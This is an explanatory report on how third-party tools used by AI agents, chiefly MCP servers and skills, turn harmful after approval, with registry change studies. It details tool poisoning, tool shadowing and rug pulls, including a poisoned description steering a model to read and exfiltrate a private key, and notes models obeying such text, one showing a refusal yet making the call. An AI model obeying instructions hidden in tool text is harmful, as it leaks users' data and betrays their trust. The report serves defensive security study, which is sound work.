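# Third-party tools in AI agents: how they turn harmful and why detection comes late

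## What does an AI agent rely on when it uses someone else's tool?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts on other systems along the way, for example by searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. The model only produces text, so to act it needs tools, which are functions that another program runs when the model outputs a call to them. Some companies write all their own tools, but many agents also use tools that outsiders write, host and update, much as most software includes other people's code.

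The common standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M AI applications to N outside services took up to M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Under a shared standard, each side does the work once, so the total falls towards M + N. This reduction in work explains why MCP spread so fast. The shared standard also means that a stranger's tool can work with almost any agent.

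### The parts, and who controls them

A *client* is the application that runs the agent, such as the chat program Claude or the code editor Cursor. It connects to tool servers, shows the model what they offer and carries out the calls the model asks for. (In the protocol's own vocabulary the application is the "host" and holds one client component per server. Everyday usage calls the whole thing the client.)

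A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an agent. A local server runs on the user's machine, where the client starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. A remote server runs on the publisher's machines, and the client reaches it over the web. The difference looks trivial to the person setting up the server. *Best Cursor MCP Servers in 2026* (Mikelionis, 2026) shows a settings entry for each kind. The local entry contains a command that starts a package and gives it the user's API key (the secret string an online service uses to recognise a customer), while the remote entry contains only a web address.

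The server describes each tool in a *tool definition*, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a format for the inputs. The server sends these definitions to the model, which reads them when it chooses a tool.

A *skill* is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. Its one required file begins with a name and a short description. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, and it reads the rest when a request seems to fit. *Plugin* has the least fixed meaning of these terms. ChatGPT's 2023 plugins were descriptions of remote web services, while a plugin in Cursor's marketplace adds a tool server with one click.

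| Arrangement | What the user adds | Where the publisher's code runs | What the publisher controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | A command that starts a package, often with an API key | The user's machine, with the user's access | Code and definitions in each release; the user holds a copy |
| Remote tool server | A web address, often with a login | The publisher's machines | Code and definitions at every moment; the user holds no copy |
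| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | Wherever the agent runs commands: a sandbox in some products, the user's machine in others | Instructions and scripts in each release |
| ChatGPT plugin (2023–24) | A listing from OpenAI's store | The publisher's machines | The service behind a fixed list of operations |

People find third-party tools in a *registry*, a public catalogue of servers, skills or software packages. The official MCP Registry stores no code, and its entries point either to a package hosted elsewhere, for instance on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages, or to a remote address. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the maintainers check that a publisher owns the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leave security scanning to the package registries and downstream marketplaces. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation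 Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, worry that users still read a listing as a sign of vetting.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an accountant at a small firm types "email this invoice to the customer" into a client with a third-party mail tool.

The client has already requested the tool server's list of tools, and the server has returned a definition for each. The definition of `send_email`, for example, has a sentence or two on what the tool does and fields for recipient, subject, body and attachment. The publisher wrote the whole definition, and the client copies it into the model's context, which is the text the model has when it produces an answer. An accountant who never opens the tool settings doesn't see this definition.

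The accountant's words go to the model, along with the invoice and the earlier conversation, under the firm's account with the AI provider. The model matches the request to a tool definition and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the inputs. No programmer wrote this call in advance. The accountant gave no address, so the model takes one from the invoice or the earlier conversation, and it also writes the covering note.

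At this point the client may stop and show the call to the accountant for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification makes this approval a "SHOULD", which means it is strongly recommended but not required for conformance. Cursor asks before calls that change real systems, according to *What Is an MCP Server?* (Mikelionis, 2026). If the accountant agrees, or if the client never asks, the call goes to the tool server. Under the protocol's architecture, the conversation stays with the client, but the model can copy details from it into the call's inputs, which the server receives (Mikelionis, 2026).

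The publisher's code then turns the inputs into a message and passes it to the mail service, using the firm's key or access token. The firm depends on the publisher most at this step, because the client cannot see whether the code sends exactly what it received or adds a recipient. Errico and colleagues report that an unofficial server for the mail service Postmark silently copied every outgoing email to attackers.

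The mail service does receive the real message, including the extra recipient, but the message arrives under the firm's key, so the service records the firm as the sender. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) describes the same effect when a server passes along a token it received from the caller, and the receiving service logs the server's actions as the token owner's.

Finally, the mail service confirms, the tool server writes a result such as "message sent", the client passes that to the model, and the model tells the accountant that the invoice is on its way. The publisher's code wrote the result, so the user's information comes from the one party whose conduct is in doubt. The firm could find out more by comparing the client's log of tool use, which the specification recommends keeping, with the mail service's own log, but on an ordinary day nobody has a reason to compare them.

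The other risks depend on whether the server is local or remote. A local server is code on the accountant's laptop. It runs with the user's credentials, network position and file system access, as Kraishan notes, so a mail tool can also read the tax folder. A remote server gets only the inputs and whatever access the firm has granted it, but nobody outside the publisher can inspect the code it runs.

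### How a tool differs from a software library

Programmers have relied on other people's code for decades, and a malicious library can steal keys too. With an agent's tools, though, a model makes the calls, and this matters in two places.

One thing an agent relies on is the tool's description, which is an input to every run. A programmer reads a library's documentation, then writes and tests a call, and the finished program runs as before even if the documentation later changes. But if someone adds the sentence "put the customer's account number in the subject line" to a mail tool's description, the model will probably do it, although no line of code has changed. Errico and colleagues argue that inspecting a fixed program before it goes live, as security reviewers are used to doing, fails with agents because nobody can determine in advance which tools an agent will call or in what order.

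A tool's description can also affect other tools, because the definitions from every server on the client share the same context. The specification recommends unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and it warns that server names may not be unique either. Servers can attach labels that describe how a tool behaves, but clients must treat those labels as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. According to a post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026), risk is a property of the whole session because users routinely mix tools from several servers. For example, a mail tool without malicious code can, by itself, send only what the model gives it. But if the session also includes a tool that reads the customer database and another that reads incoming support tickets, a stranger's ticket can instruct the model to take secrets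 from the database and send them out through the mail tool.

This applies even more to skills, which are mostly guidance. Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks whether a skill's instructions keep to its stated purpose. When a skill tells the agent to run one of its scripts, the model sees the script's output but not its code.

Permission has changed too. Errico and colleagues write that connecting two systems used to require engineers to read the interface specification, review its security and build the connector. Now an end user can do it in a minute, and the resulting authority lasts until someone withdraws it. For skills, Li and colleagues describe a single approval that holds for all later sessions and covers any action the agent can take. A software library also has standing authority, but a person wrote each call to it and somebody presumably tested that call, whereas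 an agent makes up its calls as it goes and soon makes more of them than anyone could review. Pinterest counts about 66,000 uses of MCP tools a month, according to the Japanese trade article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* from @IT. At one minute per call, checking them would take 1,100 hours a month, or about seven people working full time.

Approval prompts for each call partly address this worry by showing the user what the model is about to send. They don't show what the server does with it afterwards, which is where the harm occurred in the Postmark case.

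### From voice assistants to skill marketplaces

Third-party extensions are older than language-model agents. Outside developers wrote "skills" for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and Amazon's review did not cover the back end, the program that decides what a skill answers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lentzsch and colleagues of 90,194 Alexa skills, which found weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions, and back ends that changed after approval. ChatGPT plugins followed in 2023. OpenAI reviewed each plugin before listing it, users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and a plugin could perform only the operations on its declared list. Li and colleagues consider plugins the safest of the designs for language models. That seems right for the range of things a plugin could do, but it is less convincing for later changes,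 because the publisher's code stayed on the publisher's machines, as with Alexa, and the declared list did not fix what the code behind each operation did. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI closed them in April 2024.

MCP followed that November without a central review. Its official registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025, with self-reported entries that would be removed after the community flagged a problem (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic introduced its skill format a month later. Writing a tool server takes a programmer, but anyone who can write instructions can write a skill. By 2026, community marketplaces had hundreds of thousands of skills, according to Li and colleagues. One of these marketplaces, ClawHub, serves the open-source agent OpenClaw and held 67,453 skills with a review verdict on 31 May 2026.

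The best count of tool servers is Kraishan's, at 21,643 in the official registry in August 2026. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), a market tracker's page from December, lists 78,140. Some of the gap may be due to growth. But Kraishan also counted 72,606 version records for the same servers, and the tracker may be counting something closer to that, though it describes its listings as free of duplicates.

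Use is harder to measure than supply because no MCP registry publishes usage figures. The usual substitute is downloads of the software kits developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts these at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year, and @IT cites a figure from the MCP project of nearly 500 million. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so neither figure is a good measure of how many people use MCP. Counts of actual calls would be better evidence. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol, reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. It gives no starting number, and the foundation has an interest in showing growth. The same piece also reports that Resend passed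 one million calls in a single month.

Use of third-party tools appears to be very uneven. AgentMarketIndex measured roughly 99 million package installs over 30 days, and ten listings accounted for 64 million of them. Remote servers have no installs to count, and more than two thirds of the tracker's listings have no figure. Still, if the pattern is roughly right, a harmful change in one of a few popular packages would reach far more users than the same change in thousands of obscure ones.

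### Malicious, vulnerable and abandoned tools

A *malicious* tool does harm because its publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, intends it to, as with the Postmark imitation. A *vulnerable* tool comes from an honest author who made a mistake. Errico and colleagues give two examples. The package mcp-remote, downloaded more than 437,000 times, let a hostile server run its own code on the user's machine, and a bug in the tool server of the software company Asana exposed customers' data to other customers. An *abandoned* tool has no maintainer. It may still work well, but any flaw that turns up will stay, a report about it reaches no one, and a stranger may be able to claim the name or web address that the old owner let go. In Kraishan's census, 2,548 servers pointed to code repositories that no longer resolve. This suggests abandonment but doesn't prove it, since an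 owner may have made the code private.

Merging these groups produces alarming and useless numbers. ClawHub's automated review rated 206 of its skills (0.3%) malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. Koc and colleagues explain that the scanner behind most of the suspicious ratings often flags how much damage a skill could do, with no sign that it does any, so it would be misleading to call more than a third of the marketplace hostile. A language model produced almost all the verdicts, and the team has not yet released human labels to check them against. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, but that figure doesn't estimate how many publishers are attackers.

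A trustworthy, well-maintained tool can also pass hostile text to an agent. If a customer writes instructions for the agent in a support ticket, the ticket tool will deliver them unchanged. The attacker controls the data but not the tool, so removing or replacing the tool would not help.

The distinction between malicious, vulnerable and abandoned tools matters most for timing. A malicious tool is dangerous from its first harmful release, and from then on somebody is working to hide the harm. A vulnerable tool may be in use for months before anyone exploits it, and a researcher who finds the flaw will often tell the maintainer first so that the public warning and the fix can come out together. An abandoned tool may have no new release to examine and no maintainer to issue a warning.

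## How can a tool become harmful after it has been approved?

Someone who adds a third-party tool approves a name, which is a package in a start command for a local server or a web address for a remote one. Weeks later, the agent uses whatever that name points to at that time. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, because something can change between when a person checks it and when a program relies on it.

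A tool can become harmful after approval because the user approves a name, and the content behind that name can change. The content is the tool definition that the model reads plus the code that carries out the calls. At the time of approval, the user has seen at most the current content, and usually much less. The agent later runs whatever content is behind the name at that point. The approval is a reason to trust that run only if the content is still the same or someone has examined the changes.

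MCP does not guarantee that a tool's definition or code will stay the same after approval. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, points out that the protocol has no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content, so trust rests on a web address or a path on the local disk. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* discusses changes between check and use only for domain names. An attacker's domain can lead to a harmless address when the client checks it, then to a machine inside the company's network when the client connects. The guidance suggests that the client keep using the address it checked, but offers no equivalent for tool definitions or code.

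### The routes

The simplest way is for the publisher to release a harmful new version of a package. Many local servers start through npx, a program that downloads packages from npm and runs them. If the command uses the tag `latest`, npx fetches the newest version every time the client starts the server, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025). The publisher can therefore replace the code and the tool definitions on all those machines with a single release. Clients that install local servers with one click must first show the user the exact command in full, but a command with `latest` in it looks the same on the day of approval as on the day a harmful version comes out. The package registry lists the new version, so anyone who thinks to check can download it and compare it with the old one.

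A tool's definition can change without any new package. The definition is text in the server's reply, so whoever runs a remote server can rewrite it at any time, and a local server can build it from something it downloads. The client receives the new text and could compare it with the old. But in mid-2025 Li and Gao examined four clients (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that they fetched the latest definitions without validating them. Some settings screens list only each server's name and status. Others show each tool's description, but the user would have to remember the old wording to notice a change.

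The server can also add a tool instead of changing one. Suppose a calendar server that the accountant approved months ago starts to offer its own `send_email`. Li and Gao found that when two servers in Cursor had a tool with the same name, Cursor always called the one that came first in its list, even if the model had picked the other. The accountant's emails could therefore go through the calendar server if it came first in the settings file.

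Changes to a tool's code on a remote server are the hardest to see. The code behind `send_email` can start adding a hidden recipient while the tool's definition stays exactly the same. The code can also put harmful text into the tool's results. Li and Gao made tools deliberately fail and return error messages that led the model to fetch private data and call the tool again. This did not appear in the clients' tool lists, which show descriptions.

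An outsider can't reliably find out which tools a server gives its customers by connecting to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the tool list must not differ from one connection to the next, but it may depend on the login sent with a request. This lets an honest publisher show each customer only the tools their permissions cover, but a researcher with a test account may therefore get a different list from a customer. A hostile publisher can also ignore the rule and change the list between connections.

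A publisher may also move a server to a new host and update the registry entry under the same name, perhaps only to save money. The bigger risk is that the publisher lets the old address's domain lapse and a stranger buys it. Every client that still has that address in its settings will then connect to the stranger's machine and send any API key stored in the same entry. The stranger can get a valid security certificate, because an ordinary certificate shows only who controls the domain now.

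Li and Gao measured a similar opening for code repositories. In the summer of 2025 they collected 52,539 listings from four directories that link to code hosted elsewhere, nearly all of it on GitHub. They found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which pointed to GitHub accounts that no longer existed. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days, so anyone could then register it and recreate the repository. Another 304 listings used the old name of an account whose owner had since renamed it. GitHub forwards visitors to the new name until somebody registers the old one and recreates the repository. Together, about 1% of the listings were open to takeover, though the study did not count actual attacks. A user who already has a copy of the code is safe until the client fetches it again.

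The last route is through the publisher's account. The directory mcp.so lets publishers post sample settings for their servers. Li and Gao searched 5,659 of these samples and found nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Some publishers had misunderstood a template and pasted in their own token. A stranger who finds such a token may be able to rewrite the tool under the publisher's name. A voluntary handover looks even more normal. If a tired maintainer gives the project to a volunteer or sells it, the registry's ownership check succeeds because the new person does hold the account.

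A stolen account or a lapsed domain lets someone new change the tool. To cause harm, they still have to introduce a new package, a new definition or new server code, and how much of the change is visible to the client depends on which they choose.

| Route | What changes | Who can do it | Client | Registry | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New package version | Code, and often definitions | Anyone with publishing rights to the package | Could compare versions or file hashes | The package registry records the release | Sees it only by looking up the version |
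| Changed tool definition on a remote server | The text the model reads | Whoever runs the server | Receives the new text, but needs a saved copy to notice | An entry that holds only an address stays the same | Sees it only if the client displays descriptions |
| Changed code on a remote server, same definition | What a call does | Whoever runs the server | Can't see it | Can't see it | Sees only effects, such as a strange line in the mail service's log |
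| Server moved to another host | Where the calls go | The publisher | Sees it if it looks up the entry again | Sees the new address | Rarely sees it |
| Expired domain or freed account name | Who answers at the old address | Whoever registers it | Sees a familiar address | Sees it only by rechecking ownership | Can't see it |
| Account stolen or handed over | Who may publish | A thief or the new owner | Sees nothing until a release or definition changes | Sees a valid login | Sees it only if someone announces it |

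### How a tool list changes during use

MCP allows tool lists to change, which has legitimate uses. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a database server that may offer new tools when new tables appear. The client gets the list, with the full definitions, by sending a `tools/list` request. If the list changes later, the server can send a `list_changed` notification, which contains no definitions. The client then sends `tools/list` again to get the updated list.

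Since the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, clients receive these notifications only if they opt in. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-running request that lists the kinds of change it should be notified about. The server confirms which of them it supports and must not send notifications of any others. Servers don't have to offer these notifications, and sending them to subscribers is only a recommendation (a "SHOULD").

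A client that doesn't receive notifications relies on an expiry time, which the server also chooses. Suppose the mail server sends its list at 9:00 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the publisher changes `send_email` at 9:02. A client that has subscribed discards its copy when the notification arrives and fetches the new definition the next time it needs the list. A client that hasn't subscribed keeps the old definition until 9:05, then fetches the new one when it next needs the list. Neither update involves the user. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the lifetime is only a hint, and the server may set it to zero, in which case the client may fetch the list every time it needs it. The client in the official Python kit stores lists by default for as long as the server specifies, so developers who use the kit get this behaviour without writing any code (Model Context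 Protocol's *Caching hints*).

Stored tool lists can also keep a harmful definition in use. If the server marks its list as public, a shared gateway may store one copy and serve it to everyone behind it. If a client fails to fetch a new list, it may keep using the expired copy. A company's models could therefore keep reading a harmful description for some time after the publisher has corrected it or the server has gone offline. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional cache that lets a session start with a tool list from an earlier session and contact the server only when the model first calls one of the server's tools. The model can then read a description that is hours older than the code that answers the call.

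### What the user has to see again

The rules on tools, caching and subscriptions in the July 2026 revision don't require a client to show the user a changed definition or ask for approval again. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), a security vendor's reference page, had already described this gap in April.

The protocol's consent rules apply at other moments. When a client first connects to a local server, the user must see and approve the start command. The overview of the November 2025 revision also required clients to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool (Model Context Protocol (2025)). But a changed definition takes effect before the call, when the model reads it and decides what inputs to write. By the time the accountant sees a request to approve `send_email`, the inputs already reflect the new wording. An attentive accountant may still notice a wrong recipient. In Li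 and Gao's survey, though, three of the four clients hid the inputs behind a short summary by default, and clients also offered an auto-run mode that skips the approval request.

A client could ask the user about risky tools more often, but it would have to rely on the server's own labels to identify them. Those labels are part of the tool's definition, so a publisher can change them along with the rest of it.

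A change to a tool's login service will usually interrupt the user. The list of changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the July revision includes a rule that a client must not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server (the service that checks who is asking) and must register again if that service changes. A stranger who took over a tool's address and set up a new login service would therefore probably trigger a new login screen, but one who required no login would not.

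Clients check a server most carefully when it is first added. When a server comes with the files of a shared project, Claude Code holds it at "pending approval" until the user decides, and a downloaded project can't approve its own servers. Later changes go through more easily. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically refreshes a server's tools when it receives a `list_changed` notification. The code editor Zed does the same. This is an improvement for ordinary users because, as Sørnes and Zubiaga note in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification (#42453)*, they no longer have to restart a server to get its new tools.

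Cursor has been slower to support the notification that a server's tools have changed. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, developers complain that it ignores the notification during a session, which breaks servers that offer a login tool first and the rest afterwards. Ignoring the notification gives little protection against a harmful change, because the client still gets the current definitions when the user restarts it or switches the server off and on.

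### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's definition. This works because the model can't reliably tell a description of the tool from a command. Li and Gao built a tool for adding two numbers. Its description led the model to open a private key file with the client's own file reader and pass the contents to the tool as an extra input. The tool's code did nothing malicious, so scanning it would have found nothing.

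The text can also go in the description of an input field, which the model reads too, as Shen and colleagues note. In *tool shadowing*, the description of one tool changes how the model uses another, for instance by making it send the user's email to a different recipient. Li and Gao got this to work in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with almost every model they tried. Claude Desktop blocked some of the attempts, though it sometimes displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. Monitoring calls to the poisoned tool won't reveal this attack, because the model never calls that tool.

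In a *rug pull*, the publisher, or whoever has taken over from the publisher, makes a harmful change after the user has approved the tool. According to trackr.live, the programmer Simon Willison described the pattern in April 2025, building on work on tool poisoning by the security firm Invariant Labs. Tool poisoning, a term often mentioned alongside rug pulls, refers to a harmful payload in a tool's definition, whether it is there from the start or added later. If a server's definitions are poisoned from its first day, a good check before approval has a chance of finding them. A rug pull happens after approval and may either poison a definition or change only the code, as when a mail tool starts copying messages to a stranger.

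The distinction between poisoning and rug pulls matters because the remedies differ. Shen and colleagues sort their 38 threats by the defence each one needs, and they put these two in separate groups. They propose checking and cleaning the text of definitions to counter poisoning. To counter rug pulls, they propose signatures and packages identified by their content, so that a change can't pass under the old name. Cleaning the text would also stop a rug pull that works through a poisoned definition, provided the client does it at every fetch, but it wouldn't stop one that changes the code.

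MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, tested how often 20 agents obey poisoned tool definitions, using 45 real servers with 353 tools. The attack succeeded in 72.8% of cases against one of them, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Li and Gao tested three models in their four clients (Claude Desktop accepts only Claude), with five runs for each combination and type of attack. A simple average of their results gives a success rate of 75% for poisoned descriptions and 88% for harmful error messages. GPT-4o resisted most often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time a poisoned description called for one of the client's own tools, such as the file reader. Gemini followed the instructions even when it identified them as abnormal.

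Five runs per combination are very few, and Li and Gao claim only to have shown that the attacks are feasible. Both tests also date from 2025, so their rates are poor evidence about the models people run in late 2026, which may resist better. But better models would solve only part of the problem. If a publisher changes only the code of a remote mail server, the tool's description remains harmless and the model has no hostile text to resist. The model calls the tool correctly, and the invoice still goes to the wrong people.

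### Local copies and remote servers

A user can tie the approval of a local package to its content fairly well. If the start command names an exact version instead of `latest`, and the client checks the files against a stored hash, the code that runs next month is the same code that somebody could have examined today. The tool definitions normally come from that code, so they stay the same too, and c(n, t₁) equals c(n, t₀). The package may still load other packages without fixed versions, and it may download text or code while it runs. A reviewer can look for both in the files.

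When a tool runs on a remote server, the customer can lock only its definition. The client can store a hash of the definition and stop if it changes, but the hash has to cover the whole definition, including the descriptions of the input fields. The publisher can still replace the code between two calls without sending the client anything that looks different. A large customer might demand an outside audit of the code, but the audit would cover only the version running that day, and the publisher could change it afterwards.

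## How often do listed tools change?

If a client shows users every change to a tool, somebody might notice a harmful one when changes are rare, but most users will click through without reading when changes are constant. Two studies from 2026 measured how often entries in the official MCP Registry change. Kraishan compared the published versions of every server, and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the catalogue taken over 89 days. One found that about half of servers had changed and the other found about an eighth, but these results can both be right because the studies counted different servers over different periods.

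### A census of published versions

Kraishan downloaded the whole registry and its history in August 2026. It contained 72,606 version records, dating back to September 2025, for 21,643 servers. Only the 8,900 servers with more than one published version could show a change. Kraishan compared successive versions of each server's description, software packages and remote addresses. At least one of these had changed in 51.1% of the 8,900 servers.

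| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package withdrawn | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address withdrawn | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one change that was *silent drift*, where the server's name and identifiers stayed the same but its description or destination changed. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent, so the term includes harmless edits such as a corrected typo. About nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had a rewritten description. These descriptions are the catalogue blurbs, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and are separate from the tool definitions that the model reads.

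The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more for security. Kraishan calls these moves the closest thing to a rug pull that registry data can show, but does not claim that they were malicious and thinks most were routine migrations. An honest publisher and a thief with the publisher's login leave the same record. Either kind of move affects only new users and clients that look the entry up again. The figure doesn't depend on a few very active publishers. One server published 1,159 versions, but the share hardly changed when Kraishan counted at most 20 updates per server.

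### Change, weakness and malice

A change alone is not evidence of bad intent, so Kraishan also looked for a link between changes and security problems. A scanner searched the source code of 14,353 servers for text patterns that suggest any of eight kinds of problem. Among the 6,699 of these servers with several versions, the odds of a serious finding were 2.96 times as high for those with silent drift as for those without it. For example, if 8 in 100 servers without silent drift had a serious finding, about 20 in 100 servers with it would.

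This is a correlation, and Kraishan attributes both silent drift and serious findings to careless development. Project size may also contribute, since servers with more code had many more serious findings and the comparison doesn't adjust for size. A serious finding here usually means that a server accepts network connections without a login, which makes it vulnerable but not necessarily malicious. A registry could reasonably use silent drift to decide which servers to inspect first, but a rewritten description isn't enough to conclude that a server is hostile.

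The scanner also makes many mistakes. Kraishan checked 294 of its findings by hand, and 56% were correct. That share ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, in which outside input reaches the system's command line. The sample had the same number of findings from each class, so the 56% gives a lot of weight to rare classes that the scanner handles badly. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected would raise the share to about two thirds. Kraishan's correction reduces the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. These errors don't affect the drift figures, which come from the version records, but the odds ratio uses the uncorrected findings.

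Users who can't read code often judge servers by popularity, which is a weak signal. Half of the servers have at most one GitHub star, and the number of stars was practically uncorrelated with the number of findings across the scanned servers. When Kraishan held code size, age and a few other features constant, the odds of a serious finding fell by 22% each time the number of stars rose about 2.7-fold. But popular projects also tend to have more code, which raises the odds. Stars and the other features together explained very little of the difference between servers.

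The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. If it missed nothing, the true rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But its patterns match overt wording, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or to hide an action from the user, and without a positive case Kraishan couldn't measure how well they work. Kraishan also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. If only those count, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. The scan could have missed disguised instructions, text that a server assembles while it runs, and poisoning in remote servers with unpublished code. It also couldn't detect a rug pull that hasn't happened yet. The result is still good evidence that crude copies of the published demonstrations are rare in the registry's open code.

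Other searches found suspicious definitions. Li and Gao reported 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions in the unofficial directories they studied in 2025. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers on the open internet and flagged 47 (11%) under tool poisoning. But that category combines several tests, including one for tool lists that change without notice, and Padilla hasn't measured how often the tests are right. The difference between zero and 11% is probably due more to the detectors than to the servers.

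### Eighty-nine days of snapshots

Bharti used saved copies of the registry from a system that fetches it every four hours. The copies run from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and cover 19,099 servers. Bharti computed one hash of each server's whole entry and another of its description. A server counted as changed if the hash differed from its starting value at any time in the period, even if it later changed back.

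Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a new description. The share that changed ranged from 11.4% to 12.3% across three separate 30-day periods, so it seems fairly stable. Of the servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed.

Extrapolating from the daily change rate in the same data would greatly overstate how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the chance of a server going 30 days unchanged would be (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 64.2%. The other 35.8% would have changed, three times the share Bharti measured.

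Many of the changes come from the same servers, so this rate does not give the share of servers that change. In a registry of 1,000 servers, it means about 15 changes a day and 440 a month. If every change fell on a different server, 44% of servers would have changed by the end of the month. If the same 15 servers changed every day, only 1.5% would have. At the measured share, the 440 changes would fall on about 119 servers, or nearly four changes each. In the full data, 4,652 servers produced 15,805 changes, and the busiest 5% of all servers produced 61% of them.

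In Bharti's data, 36.7% of servers had published their current version within the past 30 days. That is close to the compounded estimate of 35.8% but doesn't confirm it, because the 36.7% includes servers that had only just joined the registry as well as older servers that had changed. The error in the compounded estimate also grows with time. It gives 73% of entries changed after 89 days, while Bharti measured 19%, though from a small number of overlapping samples.

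Because a few servers make most of the changes, an auditor with limited time might want to recheck the ones that change most often first. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes during the first 44 or 60 days and checking which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% caught about 27% of the ranked servers that later changed in any way, but only about 20% of those that changed their description. Including servers that joined after the ranking, it caught only about 10% of those that changed their description.

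Past changes do help predict later ones. Of the servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the study, 13.8% did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But at the 44-day cut, only 5% of servers had rewritten a description at all, so beyond a 5% budget the ranking gives almost no basis for choosing which servers to check. The method would do even worse against an attacker who waits before changing a tool, since tools that have never changed are ranked last.

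Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rechecking the whole catalogue periodically. Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner of registry descriptions, and so has an interest in this advice. Others can recompute most of the measurements from the released data, but not the results on the scanner itself. In those results, 747 of 18,543 current verdicts (4%) referred to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy.

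### Why the two studies differ

Kraishan's 51.1% covers up to eleven months and excludes servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed. Bharti found that about 25% changed over 89 days, but that counts a change to any field in the entry, and many of the changes were only new version numbers. Descriptions changed in 15% of cases in the census and 6.9% after 89 days in Bharti's study. These two figures are compatible, given the different periods.

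The census also reports a median of 0 days from a server's publication to its first change, counting only servers that changed at all. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed that day. This would be true for someone who installs one of these servers on the day it is published, but most users of an established tool arrive later. New servers do change the most. Bharti counted 38 changes per 1,000 server-days in a server's first week and about 7 by the tenth week, though the fall was smaller, from 20 to 7, when the comparison followed the same servers throughout. Publishers are presumably fixing early mistakes. For a user who adds a server that has been listed for months, Bharti's 11.9% a month is the better guide, though it may be a little high.

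On that figure, someone with ten typical servers would see about one entry change in a month, few enough to read. But the typical entry may stay the same because nobody works on it. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) drew 400 local servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the client, and 37.5% failed for reasons other than a missing login or package.

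Many remote servers also become unreachable while their entries stay in the registry. Bharti found only 133 servers missing from the registry at the end of the study, but Padilla could no longer reach 41.6% of one group of internet-facing servers three days after confirming them. That group came from many sources, though, and probably included short-lived test installations.

### Changes the registry doesn't record

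Neither registry study observed live tool definitions or called remote servers to see what their code did. The registry's format has no field for tool definitions, so none of Kraishan's 72,606 version records contains one. Kraishan recovered some definitions from source code, but only at a single point in time. A publisher could therefore rewrite every tool definition each week and still be counted among the three quarters that Bharti found unchanged.

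Studies that install old versions of packages can read the tool definitions, and they find much more change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 runnable servers. By the latest version, publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. These servers are far more active than the typical registry entry, averaging 18 versions each compared with about three across the registry, but they may be closer to the tools people actually use.

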